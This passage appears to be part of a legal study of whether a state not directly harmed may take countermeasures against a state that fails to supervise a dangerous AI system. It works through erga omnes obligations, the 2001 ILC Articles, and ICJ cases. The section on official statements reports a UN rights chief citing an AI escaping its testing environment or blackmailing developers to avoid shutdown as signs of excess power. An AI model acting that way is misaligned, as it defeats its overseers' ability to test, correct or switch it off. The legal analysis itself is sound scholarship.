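The narrow reading fits the text better. The Court opened its reasoning about the commons with the words "in the present context", derived its conclusion from the shared interest in the commons, and limited that conclusion to greenhouse gas emissions. The broad reading also has odd results. If a factory in H poisons a river that flows only into V, H may have broken the same customary duty, but it is hard to see why H would owe that duty to a state on another continent. So H may owe the duty to all states for one kind of harm and only to its neighbour for another.

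The other judges give little guidance. Jackson and Paddeu report that only two, Dire Tladi and Abdulqawi Yusuf, mentioned the erga omnes question in their separate texts. Tladi discussed how obligations erga omnes relate to peremptory norms. Yusuf complained that the Court had not examined whether small island states and others hit hardest by climate change are injured states under Article 42. According to Papadaki (2026), he also accused the Court of reformulating the General Assembly's question, which was about states that harm more vulnerable states.

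Urs (2025), in *Open the Floodgates*, finds the Court's reasoning on non-injured states thin, which has some bearing on how much weight the passage can carry. She notes that the Assembly had asked about injured, specially affected and particularly vulnerable states, and that the Court brought in non-injured states on its own initiative. The commentary that the Court cited relied on the Law of the Sea Tribunal's 2011 opinion, and members of the Commission had disagreed in 2018 about whether the duty to protect the atmosphere is erga omnes. The Court had also never before said that any state may invoke responsibility for breach of a *customary* obligation erga omnes. Its earlier rulings in favour of non-injured states rested on the interpretation of particular treaties.

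Commentators disagree about whether the older criteria still apply. Urs observes that the Court mentioned neither the importance of the rights nor the lack of an injured state, which suggests that a common interest may now be enough. Jackson and Paddeu think the opinion can be reconciled with the earlier cases, because duties about common goods often cannot be divided between pairs of states. But they argue that the Court did not explain how to tell which rules on common goods qualify. It said that only "certain" rules do, but relied only on the common interest, which every common good involves by definition.

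H could not simply dismiss the opinion as badly reasoned. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but the American Society of International Law counts this as only the fifth unanimous one in the Court's history, and 96 states made oral statements in the proceedings. The opinion therefore has great authority on climate change, but it lends much less to an extension that nobody argued before the Court.

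### Shared networks as a commons

No international court has yet ruled that a duty concerning AI is owed to all states, so T would have to argue from existing cases. The argument closest to the climate opinion is that global networks are a common good. Every state depends on the systems that route internet traffic and look up web addresses, and on cables that cross the seabed outside any state's territory. If a runaway AI system in H corrupted the routing of traffic worldwide, the same omission by H would have exposed both V and T, so H could not have protected V while neglecting T.

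The Court's reference to "global common goods" seems to leave room for this argument, but in its next sentence the Court wrote only of environmental commons. Networks also differ from the atmosphere in ways that might matter to a court. Companies and governments own the equipment, most of it stands on some state's territory, and a government can disconnect its part. T could fairly reply that territory isn't decisive, since each state also has sovereignty over the air above it and the Court still treated the atmosphere as a commons. But T would still have to explain why this rule should be among the "certain" rules on common goods that qualify, and the Court has given no test for identifying them.

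The argument also covers only some incidents. V's payment network belongs to V or its banks, and H's duty to prevent harm to it seems bilateral, like the duty not to poison a neighbour's river. Likewise, Australia may have a grievance over the intrusion into the Medicare portal, but it is hard to see how Canada would. T would have a stronger claim if the system had used a method that could disable payment systems everywhere. Its complaint would then concern the danger to a shared system, and V's loss would be evidence of that danger.

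### A threat to humanity

If a system could cause human extinction, the duty to control it seems to satisfy every criterion the Court has used. No right is more important than survival, and H cannot expose V to extinction without exposing T as well. If states have a common interest in the atmosphere, they surely have one in human survival.

A common interest helps to show to whom H owes a duty, but not whether H has one. In the climate opinion, the Court established the duty to prevent environmental harm before it asked who could invoke it. T would be using the common interest to create the duty as well. The Court rejected that kind of reasoning in 1966, in the case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought against South Africa over its rule in what is now Namibia. It held that a right does not exist merely because it would be desirable. The Court has since become far more willing to let states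 sue in the common interest, but over duties that it found in treaties.

The argument would also cover too many obligations. Jackson and Paddeu quote two leading scholars, James Crawford and Martti Koskenniemi, who both asked which multilateral obligations do *not* serve some collective interest. Financial crises and pandemics also threaten many countries at once. If a widely shared interest were enough to make a duty owed to all states, almost any failure of regulation in H could give every other government legal grounds to object.

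T should therefore first try to persuade others that the harm-prevention duty covers AI. If it succeeds, the threat to humanity is a powerful reason to say that H owes that duty to all states, at least for systems that could cause a global catastrophe. Experts' disagreement about the probability of such a catastrophe would still weaken T's case. Urs also doubts that other states are necessarily uninjured when a state breaches duties protecting the global commons, and if a system endangers everybody, T may be an injured state too.

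### The right to life

If T relies on the right to life, it invokes a duty that H certainly has. In 1970 the Court's examples of obligations owed to all states (erga omnes) included those concerning the basic rights of the human person. In its July 2024 opinion on Israel's conduct in occupied Palestinian territory, the Court also counted certain obligations under human rights law as erga omnes. Judge Bruno Simma wrote in 2005 that at least the core obligations of human rights law have this status. That core very likely includes the right to life.

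But the ban on arbitrary killing is much easier to see as every state's concern than the duty to protect people from others. T must rely on the duty to protect, which here requires H to supervise a private laboratory. If every failure to protect concerned all states, T could also complain about lax mine inspections and speed limits in H.

Claus Kreß, a judge appointed for the Genocide Convention case between The Gambia and Myanmar, distinguished obligations central to a convention's common purpose from those "markedly peripheral" to it. T could argue by analogy that supervising a system capable of mass killing is central to protecting life, while routine safety inspections are not. The argument is reasonable, but Kreß gave only his own view, about a different treaty, and the Court has not adopted his distinction.

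Another reason for caution is that the Court did not say in 2025 whether human rights duties are erga omnes. It recorded the argument that they already were, but based its conclusion on the commons instead. The right to life is also missing from the Commission's list of peremptory norms, but this matters less because the list is not exhaustive and an obligation can be erga omnes without being peremptory.

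Erga omnes status would not solve the problem of territory either, because it lets more states complain without widening the group of people whom H must protect. If H owes no duty under human rights law to people in V, T cannot complain on their behalf. T would have a stronger case about the danger to H's own population. Letting other states object when a government fails its own people is one of the main uses of obligations erga omnes, though relying on it here may seem an indirect way to deal with a threat from abroad.

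### Duties that already run to every state

T needs no new law if the harm itself breaches an established obligation erga omnes. If H's armed forces use AI to invade a neighbour, or its government uses AI to plan a genocide or enforce a system of racial discrimination, the same states may complain as if H had done so without AI.

However, most of these obligations concern what H itself does. H does not commit aggression when a private laboratory's system escapes and attacks V's power grid, unless the laboratory's conduct is attributable to H. Genocide is a partial exception because states must also prevent it, but it requires an intention to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The definition could cover a militia that used a system in H for that purpose, but not a malfunction that killed people at random.

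T has a slightly stronger argument if the harm is environmental. If H failed to take reasonable care over a system that controlled industrial equipment, and the system caused a serious spill on the high seas, T could rely on the Law of the Sea Tribunal's 2011 opinion and the Court's reference to the high seas as a commons. T would still have to extend the climate holding, which concerned greenhouse gases, but extending it to a spill is a much smaller step than extending it to software.

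Many data centres run on electricity from fossil fuels, and the climate opinion clearly covers H's duty to regulate the resulting emissions. T may therefore find it easier to establish a legal interest in a data centre's power supply than in the dangerous system running inside it. But T could not cite H's emissions to force H to switch off a model, because a countermeasure must aim to end the breach that justifies it.

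None of these arguments works well for the original example. If the system has only disabled V's payment network, without endangering lives or any shared system, T's adviser should assume that H owed the duty to V alone. T's position improves as the danger grows, and it is strongest when a system threatens many lives, including lives in H, and H has done nothing to supervise it.

### Official statements about AI as a common concern

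T might hope to fill the gap with public officials' statements. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI, warning of existential risk* (2026) reports that he urged the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines for the technology. He also wanted independent verification in place of self-reporting. He suggested that a system is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off.

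According to The Next Web, the United Nations Secretary-General gave much the same warning in July 2026, and the UN's scientific panel on AI found that capabilities are outpacing the understanding needed to govern them. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, but a year later governments had not done so.

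Türk's speech fits T's case well, since he addressed host states directly and described a danger to everyone. But he is an international official, not a state, and the Human Rights Council cannot bind states. H could also quote his request in its defence, because it implies that the red lines are not yet law. Governments would have less need to negotiate them if they were already binding.

A government's own statements carry more weight, because they can be evidence of custom. A government can even bind itself through a public declaration, but according to the International Law Commission, this depends on whether it intended to take on a legal obligation, which others must judge from the facts and circumstances. A minister who calls AI a danger to humanity, or who proposes a treaty, has described a problem or a policy rather than taken on an obligation. If H's government had publicly promised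 to shut down any system that escaped its operators' control, T's adviser should check the exact words and to whom H made the promise.

Domestic and regional laws have a similar limit. The European Union has banned certain AI practices since February 2025, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Next Web points out that these bans all concern how people use AI on other people, and none limits what a system may be able to do. Even a ban on dangerous capabilities would not by itself create a duty that European states owed to the rest of the world.

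Once a duty exists, official language can still help to show who can enforce it. The climate treaties describe climate change as "a common concern of humankind". That phrase did not create the parties' duties under the treaties, but the Court relied on it when it decided that parties owe those duties to one another collectively. Governments that negotiate a treaty on AI should therefore pay attention to the wording of its preamble.

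States will also have a chance to influence the general rule. Jackson and Paddeu note that in 2025 the International Law Commission put the identification and consequences of obligations erga omnes on its long-term programme of work. If T believes that control of dangerous AI is a duty owed to every state, it should say so to the Commission in legal terms, because a speech about shared risks is unlikely to count as *opinio juris*.

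## Is the responding state itself injured?

If H's breach has injured T, T does not need to settle whether non-injured states may take countermeasures, because hardly anyone disputes that injured states may. T's adviser should therefore check whether T is injured before considering any other basis for acting. Under Article 42 of the 2001 Articles, the answer depends on what kind of duty H broke and how the breach affects T.

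### A duty that H owes to T individually

The simplest case is a treaty between H and T alone. If H had agreed to shut down any system that T's safety institute flagged as dangerous, a refusal would injure T even if the system had done no damage anywhere. H would also injure T by breaking a binding promise it had made to T on its own initiative.

A duty under custom or a multilateral treaty can also run between two states at a time. The International Law Commission's example is the duty to protect foreign embassies. Nearly every state has joined the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, but H owes it to T to protect T's embassy. If the system broke into that embassy's computers and H did nothing, T would have a good argument that H had injured it, regardless of what had happened to V.

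The *Corfu Channel* duty seems to work in the same way, since Albania wronged the United Kingdom by failing to warn the British ships. If H knowingly lets a system attack several countries, it wrongs each of them separately. T's adviser should therefore ask T's own banks, hospitals and network operators whether the system has reached them too. Even a modest attack could make T an injured state, although its countermeasures would have to be proportionate to that injury.

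### A breach that specially affects T

Even when H owed the duty to a group of states or to all states, T may be injured if the breach "specially affects" it. The Commission's example is pollution of the high seas that washes toxic residue onto one country's beaches or closes its coastal fisheries. Every state may have an interest in clean seas, but this harm sets that country apart from the others.

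The Commission did not define what kind of effect a state must suffer or how large it must be, and left this to be judged case by case. *The Countermeasures of Others*, a 2024 article by Jackson and Paddeu on how states may cooperate in countermeasures, calls the category "somewhat elusive".

The test compares states with one another, so harm that all states suffer about equally may leave none of them specially affected. Suppose H breaks a duty owed to all states, and its runaway system disrupts internet routing to about the same degree in every country for two days. H would then face fewer injured states than if the system had cut off a single country.

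In practice the result may be less strange, because harm is rarely spread evenly. A country that runs its hospitals or power grid over the affected networks may suffer far more than its neighbours. If the system causes damage inside many countries, each may also be able to rely on a duty that H owed to it individually, without having to show that it was harmed more than others.

Neither answer helps much when a system endangers the whole world but has not yet harmed anyone. T's people might all die, but so might everyone else's. Urs questioned whether other states are really uninjured by a breach that affects the global commons, and that doubt applies even more strongly here. Still, T would be asking a court to drop the comparison on which the Commission built the test.

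### The United States' claim over Ukraine

Governments have a reason to read "specially affected" broadly, because specially affected states have an undisputed right to act. Jackson and Paddeu discuss a prominent attempt by the United States, which has claimed that Russia's war injures it too because it supports Ukraine.

The claim has some basis in the wording. Aggression breaches a duty owed to all states, and the United States has spent much more than most countries on supporting Ukraine. The Commission's commentary does not expressly exclude financial effects.

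The objection to this reading is that any state could become injured by choosing to help the victim, which would erase the distinction between Articles 42 and 48. The Commission drew that distinction deliberately. Its 1996 draft had treated all other states as injured by an international crime, and the 2001 text replaced this with a narrow definition of injury and a separate article for non-injured states.

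The objection seems right. A state could still claim to be injured by consequences it did not choose, such as a neighbour that receives hundreds of thousands of refugees. If T lends V money to rebuild its payment network, T has chosen to bear that cost and should not expect the loan to make it an injured state. T would have a stronger claim if the attack on V had released a toxic cloud that drifted over the border.

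The American claim is also some evidence that the right of non-injured states to take countermeasures is not secure. A government confident in that right would have less need to stretch the definition of injury, though the United States may simply have wanted a second argument.

### Treaties of mutual restraint

T can also be injured without being specially affected, if H's breach radically changes the position of every other state to which H owes the duty. The change must affect how those states continue to enjoy their rights or perform their own obligations.

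The Commission's standard example is a disarmament treaty. Each party gives up weapons because the others do the same, so if one secretly rearms, the others lose their reason to stay disarmed. A treaty creating a nuclear-free zone works similarly. The Commission also mentions the Antarctic Treaty, which bars new claims to territory. If one party claimed an unclaimed part of Antarctica, all the others would be injured and could demand that it annul the claim, even if none had lost money.

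A future AI treaty could have the same structure. Suppose H, T and forty other states agree not to train systems above a set level of capability until inspectors have approved the safety measures. Each government accepts the delay and the commercial cost on the understanding that its rivals will too. If H then trains such a system in secret, T has to choose between falling behind and abandoning its own restraint. T would have a strong claim to be injured as soon as H broke the agreement. It would not have to wait for an accident, prove a loss, or show that the duty was erga omnes.

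This would remove most of the difficulties that T faces under existing law, but only for some provisions of the treaty. The Commission wanted the category to stay narrow, and not every breach of such a treaty qualifies. If H filed an inspection report a month late, for example, the breach would not qualify, because T could carry on as before. Unlike a promise of mutual restraint, a promise to protect citizens from harmful AI would ordinarily give T only the rights of a non-injured state, because H's failure to protect its own people would not make it harder for T to protect T's.

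Negotiators can settle much of this in advance. They could state that each party's restraint depends on the others', which would support a claim of injury, or specify who may respond to a breach and how. They could also require the parties to go to an inspectorate or a tribunal before responding. Such special rules take priority over the general ones in the 2001 Articles where the two conflict.

T might be able to suspend the AI treaty itself, as Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows for material breaches of this type, but then two states would be training dangerous systems instead of one. The Commission recognised that the other parties to such a treaty may prefer to keep it in force. T could instead keep observing the training limit and suspend H's landing rights under the air services treaty, subject to the usual conditions for countermeasures.

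No AI treaty of this kind is yet in force between the main host states. The Commission did not restrict the category to treaties, but it expected most examples to come from them. T would struggle to find a customary rule under which states limit their AI development in return for others doing the same.

### What a non-injured state may claim

If T meets none of these tests, it can still invoke H's responsibility under Article 48, provided it has a legal interest in the duty H broke. T does not need other states' agreement to do this, and it may do so alongside an injured state such as V.

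Article 48 concerns formal claims. Any government may criticise H or urge it to behave better without showing a legal interest, but T must show one to make a specific legal demand or start a case. T must then give H notice of its claim, as an injured state would, and can lose the right to claim by waiving it or by accepting the situation for too long.

If T demands that H end the breach and guarantee not to repeat it, H might have to bring the AI system under proper supervision and commit to inspections. Unlike an injured state, T can demand reparation only for V or the people whom the duty protects, a limit that the International Court of Justice confirmed in paragraph 443 of its climate opinion. T therefore could not recover its own spending on emergency cyber defences from H.

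The difference appeared in one of the earliest cases at the Court's predecessor. In 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* pass through the Kiel Canal, which the Treaty of Versailles had opened to all nations. Four states sued. France sought damages on behalf of the company that had chartered the ship, and won them in 1923. Japan had no economic interest in the voyage and asked only for a declaration that Germany had broken the treaty.

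The Commission expected that T might also have to show that it was acting in the victim's interest when claiming reparation for somebody else. If V is the victim, its government can confirm this with a letter, so T should ask for one. This is harder when a state has harmed its own people, because their government is the wrongdoer. The Commission acknowledged that it could not solve every such case, and that this part of Article 48 went somewhat beyond existing law.

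### Belgium v. Senegal

Modern courts have accepted claims by states that had suffered no injury. Hissène Habré, whose government in Chad had tortured and killed opponents, fled to Senegal in 1990. The Convention against Torture required Senegal to prosecute him or send him to Belgium for trial, and Belgium sued in 2009 because Senegal had done neither.

Belgium argued that it had a particular interest because it had opened its own case against Habré and requested his extradition. In 2012 the International Court of Justice found that it did not have to decide whether Belgium had such an interest. All parties to the convention share an interest in preventing torture and ensuring that torturers do not escape justice, so Belgium could bring its claim simply as a party. The Court ordered Senegal to submit the case for prosecution without further delay if it did not extradite Habré, and a special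 court in Senegal convicted him in 2016.

Like T's problem, Belgium's complaint concerned a host state's failure to deal with something dangerous on its territory. But Belgium could rely on a treaty that set out exactly what Senegal had to do and gave the Court jurisdiction, while T has no equivalent treaty on AI.

### The Gambia v. Myanmar

The Gambia had less connection with the wrong it complained of. In 2019 it brought a case against Myanmar, on another continent, over the treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority whom Myanmar's forces had attacked. The International Court of Justice (2020) recorded in an early order that The Gambia asked for punishment of the perpetrators, guarantees of non-repetition, and reparation in the interest of the victims, including their safe return and respect for their citizenship.

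Myanmar (2021) objected that the Genocide Convention did not let uninjured parties sue. Even if it did, Myanmar said, their right was secondary to that of specially affected parties, most obviously Bangladesh, which had received a large influx of Rohingya refugees. The Court rejected the objection in its preliminary judgment, *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022). It held that the victims' nationality did not matter and that the effect on Bangladesh did not reduce any other party's right to assert the common interest. By analogy, H could not block T's claim merely by showing that V had suffered more.

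In its final judgment on 19 November 2026, the Court held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. It ordered Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely, to restore or replace their property, and to pay compensation where that was not enough. Myanmar has two years to report on what it has restored and what compensation it proposes.

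According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), this was the first time the Court had ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. Myanmar had argued that states hardly ever made such claims, and the only arguable precedent that EJIL: Talk! mentions is a Dutch submission in the *Arctic Sunrise* arbitration. A judgment of the Court now supports this part of Article 48, though the case concerned a treaty. The Court declined The Gambia's request to order citizenship for all Rohingya because it considered this beyond what was appropriate.

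Agence France-Presse reported in *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) that Myanmar's government called the decision a "great disappointment". If Myanmar ignores the order, The Gambia may have a new argument that it is directly injured and may therefore take countermeasures in its own right. The Commission's examples of duties owed to one state individually include a binding judgment that imposes obligations on one party to a case for the other's benefit. Myanmar would reply that the reparation benefits the Rohingya and not The Gambia. The Gambia seems to have the stronger argument, since it won the order and the judgment binds Myanmar towards it.

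### Standing does not give a court jurisdiction

To bring a claim against H, T needs both standing, which means being the right state to bring it, and a court with jurisdiction to hear it. The International Court of Justice's jurisdiction depends on H's consent. *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) treats jurisdiction and standing separately even at the remedies stage, addressing whether the Court had jurisdiction to order reparation before whether The Gambia could request it.

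In both cases, consent to the court's jurisdiction came from a treaty. Senegal had accepted the disputes clause in the Convention against Torture, and Myanmar had accepted Article IX of the Genocide Convention. Bangladesh had the better claim to be specially affected, but its reservation to Article IX would have made it hard for Bangladesh to sue. A state with a strong claim of injury may therefore have no court to sue in, even when an uninjured state can bring the case.

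A treaty's disputes clause covers only disputes about that treaty. T could not use the Genocide Convention to complain that H regulated an AI laboratory badly, unless the complaint was about genocide. To bring a claim for a breach of customary international law, T would usually need H to agree to the particular case or to have made a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. Fewer than half of UN members have made such a declaration, many with exceptions, and neither the United States nor China has one in force.

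T can also lose part of its case if it does not raise every claim with H before suing. Belgium accused Senegal of breaching customary law as well as the torture convention, but the Court found it had no jurisdiction over the customary claims because the two governments had not been in dispute about them when Belgium sued. T's letters to H should therefore name every duty T might later rely on.

Even where T has standing and a court to hear its claim, the right to bring that claim does not establish a right to withhold performance of a treaty. *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress* (2022) noted that the question of countermeasures for breaches of obligations erga omnes was not before the Court in The Gambia's case.

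## Article 54 and the question it left open

When the International Law Commission drafted Article 54 of the 2001 Articles, it considered whether a state in T's position may take countermeasures and decided to leave the question open. Lawyers who favour third-party countermeasures (those taken by a non-injured state) and lawyers who oppose them both cite the article, so T's adviser needs to know the legal effect of its wording and how the Commission arrived at that wording.

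### The text, clause by clause

Article 54 is a single sentence. Its parts, in order, are:

- "This chapter does not prejudice the right". The chapter is the one on countermeasures, Articles 49 to 54. Nothing in it takes away a right that a state has from some other source.
- "of any State, entitled under article 48, paragraph 1". These are the non-injured states with a legal interest in the duty.
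- "to take lawful measures against that State". The target is the state responsible for the breach. The article does not define "lawful measures".
- "to ensure cessation of the breach and reparation". These are the permitted aims. Unlike Article 48, Article 54 does not mention assurances that H will not repeat the breach.
- "in the interest of the injured State or of the beneficiaries". The same limit applies to claims for reparation under Article 48.

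The International Law Commission adds in its commentary that the articles do not cover action by international organisations. If T and its neighbours each suspend their own treaties with H, they are acting individually, even if they coordinate. Article 54 does not apply if a regional organisation bans H's airlines through its own institutions, or if the Security Council imposes sanctions.

### What a saving clause does

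Lawyers call a provision like this a saving clause. It preserves existing rights without creating new ones. Suppose a tenancy agreement provides that nothing in it affects the tenant's rights under housing law. The tenant can rely on that clause to keep a dog only if housing law already gives tenants that right.

The Commission found only sparse practice, from a limited number of states, and "no clearly recognized entitlement" of non-injured states to take countermeasures. It therefore left the matter to the further development of international law.

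The Commission did not find that custom forbids such measures. But the uncertainty helps H more than T, because T has to show that custom excuses its suspension of the air services treaty, while H does not have to show that custom forbids it.

### Why the text refers to "lawful measures"

Peter Tomka, who chaired the Commission's Drafting Committee in 2001, explained in a statement published by the United Nations that the committee had deliberately avoided the word "countermeasures". He said some members believed that non-injured states should have the right to take countermeasures when a state breaches a duty protecting a collective interest, while others believed that only injured states should. The clause was meant to preserve both positions.

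Opponents of countermeasures by non-injured states can read "lawful measures" in Article 54 to mean retorsion, such as ending voluntary aid. Supporters can answer that a justified countermeasure is also lawful, and that retorsion never needed a saving clause. That is a fair point, but it doesn't prove that countermeasures by non-injured states are justified, which depends on customary international law.

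The word "lawful" also appears in Article 41, which requires states to cooperate "through lawful means" to end serious breaches of peremptory norms. Even if H had committed such a breach, T could not use the duty to cooperate to justify its measures, because they would still have to be lawful on some other ground.

H might argue that other articles ban countermeasures by non-injured states. Article 49 begins "An injured State may only take countermeasures against", which at first glance seems to allow only injured states to take them. Tomka explained that "only" limits the target and purpose of the measures. H might also point to Article 22, which excuses countermeasures taken in accordance with the chapter on countermeasures, because that chapter sets rules only for injured states. Tomka said that Article 22 contains its own implied reservation, so it does not rule out excusing measures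 by non-injured states as well. These explanations come from a speech, not the articles, but they fit the text. The Commission would have had no reason to reserve a question in Article 54 if it had already settled it in Article 22 or Article 49.

### The draft of 2000

A year earlier, the Commission had come close to giving T the right it wants. James Crawford, the Commission's last special rapporteur on state responsibility (the member who prepares the drafts), accepted that existing law did not clearly support third-party countermeasures. But he thought that rules built for disputes between two states were "plainly inadequate" for gross violations of human rights (quoted in Dawidowicz 2015, *Third-party countermeasures*). A year after NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo, he also feared that states without a peaceful way to enforce fundamental norms would intervene in less desirable ways.

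The Drafting Committee provisionally adopted a text in August 2000, which the International Law Commission printed in its report for that year. Draft Article 54 had three paragraphs:

1. A non-injured state with a legal interest could take countermeasures "at the request and on behalf of" an injured state, but only to the extent that the injured state could take them itself.
2. Any state could take countermeasures, in the interest of those whom the duty protected, after a serious breach of a duty owed to the international community as a whole and essential to its fundamental interests. A breach was serious if it was a gross or systematic failure that risked substantial harm to those interests.
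3. States acting at the same time had to cooperate to make sure that they met the usual conditions for countermeasures.

The Commission's chairman, Chusei Yamada, presented the draft to the General Assembly's legal committee that October. According to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 14th meeting* (2000), he explained that a state acting under the second paragraph needed no request, even if there was an injured state. He also said that the third paragraph covered the collective effect of the measures, which can be disproportionate even when each state's response to the breach is proportionate.

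Under this draft, T could have suspended H's landing rights at V's request if H had owed the duty to T as well as V. T would not have needed a request if H had owed the duty to all states, the duty had been essential to their fundamental interests, and H's failure to control the system had been gross or systematic. If H was already in breach, T might have been able to act before the system harmed anyone, since a risk of substantial harm was enough to make a breach serious.

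### What governments objected to

Governments replied in speeches in late 2000 and in written comments in early 2001. Their most common worry was that strong states would use the new right against weak ones. Botswana feared that powerful states would use it against weaker states they disliked for other reasons. Tanzania called countermeasures a threat to small and weak states, and Iran saw a risk of economic coercion. Greece considered the concept archaic. Germany warned that states might pass off disproportionate acts as countermeasures, which would discredit the concept.

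The draft applied the usual conditions to non-injured states, but the worry was still reasonable because it would have let many more states judge for themselves whether there had been a breach. Crawford responded by limiting the right to gross and well-attested breaches. That limit might work for a massacre with thousands of witnesses, but it would be harder to apply to a regulator's failure to supervise a laboratory.

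Other objections concerned the Security Council. Mexico complained that the draft did not do justice to the United Nations' role as guardian of peace and security (Crawford 2001, *Fourth report on State responsibility*). Algeria wanted collective countermeasures to stay within an institutional framework. Greece wanted to bar individual states from taking countermeasures once the Council was dealing with the matter. Russia objected that letting states act at an injured state's request would allow big powers to play "international policemen", although it seemed to accept an exception for the most serious breaches.

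Dawidowicz replies that the Council's job is to restore peace rather than enforce the law, and that it has often taken no enforcement action against serious breaches, such as those in Cambodia, Burma and Syria. His point has particular weight for AI because the United States and China, home to the leading developers, are permanent members of the Council and can veto any measure against themselves.

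The remaining objection was that the draft had no basis in existing law. Japan wrote this about the first paragraph and wanted the first two paragraphs deleted. Israel thought the draft went beyond existing law. China argued that it contradicted the basic principle that only an injured state may take countermeasures, and that it was inconsistent with proportionality. Ian Brownlie, a British member of the Commission, called it *lex horrenda*, a horrible law.

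The draft also had supporters. Spain called it correct, and Italy suggested going further. Chile and Costa Rica accepted that non-injured states could take countermeasures over breaches of obligations erga omnes. France wanted states to be free to respond to a serious breach whether or not an injured state had asked them to. Austria asked for a more precise procedure, perhaps with a duty to negotiate joint countermeasures. South Africa, speaking for the Southern African Development Community, described the draft as part of a compromise that recognised that some particularly serious wrongs may call for a response from the whole community.

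However, some governments that accepted the draft agreed with its critics that it was new. The Netherlands called it innovative, Jordan called the concept new, and Argentina wanted the Commission to treat it as progressive development of the law. Their comments are evidence that they would have accepted such a rule, but not that they thought it already existed.

### The compromise of May 2001

Some states objected to more than draft Article 54. The United Kingdom, the United States and Japan opposed a detailed chapter on countermeasures and preferred to expand the single article that lists them as an excuse for a breach. They also wanted to delete the chapter on serious breaches, on which the second paragraph of draft Article 54 depended. Mexico opposed any rules on countermeasures because it thought rules would make them respectable.

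The United Kingdom proposed a saving clause instead. According to Dawidowicz, Crawford took up the idea to avoid endangering approval of the articles as a whole. On 18 May 2001 he reported a compromise to the full Commission. The compromise would keep the chapter on countermeasures, simplify its procedural conditions and delete draft Article 54.

Few members of the International Law Commission seem to have been pleased that a saving clause replaced the draft article. The Commission's *Summary record of the 2683rd meeting* (2001) shows that Bruno Simma regretted the loss of the draft, especially its second paragraph, but preferred losing it to jeopardising the whole project. John Dugard had also wanted to keep that paragraph. Maurice Kamto welcomed the deletion because he thought the draft did not match what states did. James Kateka of Tanzania complained that the saving clause brought the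 idea back "through the back door", and another member called it a "non-law clause".

The deletion helped T in one way. The Drafting Committee recognised that the deletion might weaken the protection of collective interests, and partly for that reason it kept the provision in Article 48 that lets a non-injured state claim reparation for others.

### Counting the comments

Christian Tams, a legal scholar who has written a book on enforcing obligations erga omnes, thinks the Commission misread the governments' comments. He argues that more governments accepted countermeasures by all states against serious breaches than criticised them, and that most would have found such a provision acceptable. Others read the same comments as showing that most governments either opposed the draft or feared abuse.

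The comments of 38 governments and groups of governments can be sorted roughly as follows:

| Response to the draft | Governments |
|---|---|
| Opposed it, or wanted a saving clause instead (7) | China, Cuba, Israel, Japan, Mexico, United Kingdom, United States |
| Feared abuse of countermeasures, or wanted them kept within an institution (11) | Algeria, Botswana, Cyprus, Greece, Guatemala, Hungary, Iran, Iraq, Slovakia, South Korea, Tanzania |
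| Accepted it, sometimes with changes (9) | Australia, Austria, Chile, Costa Rica, France, Italy, Netherlands, South Africa (for the southern African states), Spain |
| Seemed to accept part of it, or wanted tighter limits (6) | Argentina, Germany, Jordan, Poland, Russia, Slovenia |
| Undecided or unclear (5) | Brazil, Denmark (for the Nordic states), India, Indonesia, Sierra Leone |

Tams is right that acceptance was more common than outright rejection. Of 38 governments or groups, 15 accepted at least part of the idea and seven opposed the draft. But 15 is not a majority, and to reach one he would have to assume that several of the hesitant governments would have gone along with the draft.

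The opposite count is also correct if it includes every state that either opposed the draft or mentioned abuse. That gives 22 of the 38, because Germany, India, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and the Nordic states also raised the danger of abuse. But a government can fear that states will abuse a right without denying that the right should exist. Tanzania, Greece and Guatemala criticised countermeasures in general, including those by injured states, and nobody concludes from this that injured states have no right to take them.

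Some governments are also hard to classify. South Africa, speaking for the Southern African Development Community, appeared to support the draft, but two of the Community's members, Botswana and Tanzania, raised objections of their own. Dawidowicz finds a similar inconsistency between words and conduct, since on his reading the United States, the United Kingdom and Tanzania had all taken third-party countermeasures themselves.

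The Commission's decision was therefore reasonable, although the record did not require it. A draft with this much opposition, including from three permanent members of the Security Council, could have caused the failure of a project that had taken more than four decades. The comments are weak evidence of custom for either side, because most of them concerned what the Commission should write and many UN members did not comment.

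### What the International Court of Justice said in Nicaragua

The best judicial authority for H is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, which predates all of these drafts. The Court held that the United States had broken international law by, among other things, arming rebels against Nicaragua's government and laying mines in or near its ports. The United States claimed to be acting in collective self-defence, chiefly of El Salvador, where it accused Nicaragua of arming the opposition. The Court rejected this claim because supplying arms to rebels is not an armed attack and so does not give rise to a right of self-defence.

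In paragraph 249 the Court considered whether Nicaragua's alleged acts could justify the American conduct in some other way. It said they could at most have justified proportionate countermeasures by the victims, namely El Salvador, Honduras or Costa Rica. The acts "could not justify counter-measures taken by a third State, the United States", and particularly not intervention involving the use of force.

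On a broad reading, this rules out all third-party countermeasures. The word "particularly" supports that reading, because it suggests that force was only the worst example of what the Court had already excluded. T could then neither suspend a treaty nor send troops on V's behalf.

On a narrow reading, the Court rejected only forcible measures, or only measures in response to wrongs done to particular neighbours. It had to decide on the use of force, and it did not discuss whether non-injured states may respond peacefully to a breach of a duty owed to all states. A supporter of the broad reading could object that the case did involve such a duty, because the Court had accepted that arming rebels may breach the ban on the use of force, which every state has an interest in upholding. But the Court treated the matter as one between Nicaragua and its neighbours.

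The narrow reading seems better. The Court dealt with the point in two sentences, without examining any practice of peaceful third-party countermeasures. The Commission evidently did not think the judgment had settled the question, because it described the law as uncertain 15 years later. Its commentary on Article 54 cites the case only for the rule that a state may not use force in another's defence unless the victim requests it. The Commission drew this comparison with collective self-defence because, in the cases it had reviewed, where there was a main victim, states had acted at that victim's request.

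H would still quote paragraph 249, so T needs an answer ready. If H owed its duty to V alone, the choice of reading doesn't matter in the case of the attack on V's payment network.

### What Article 54 can be cited for

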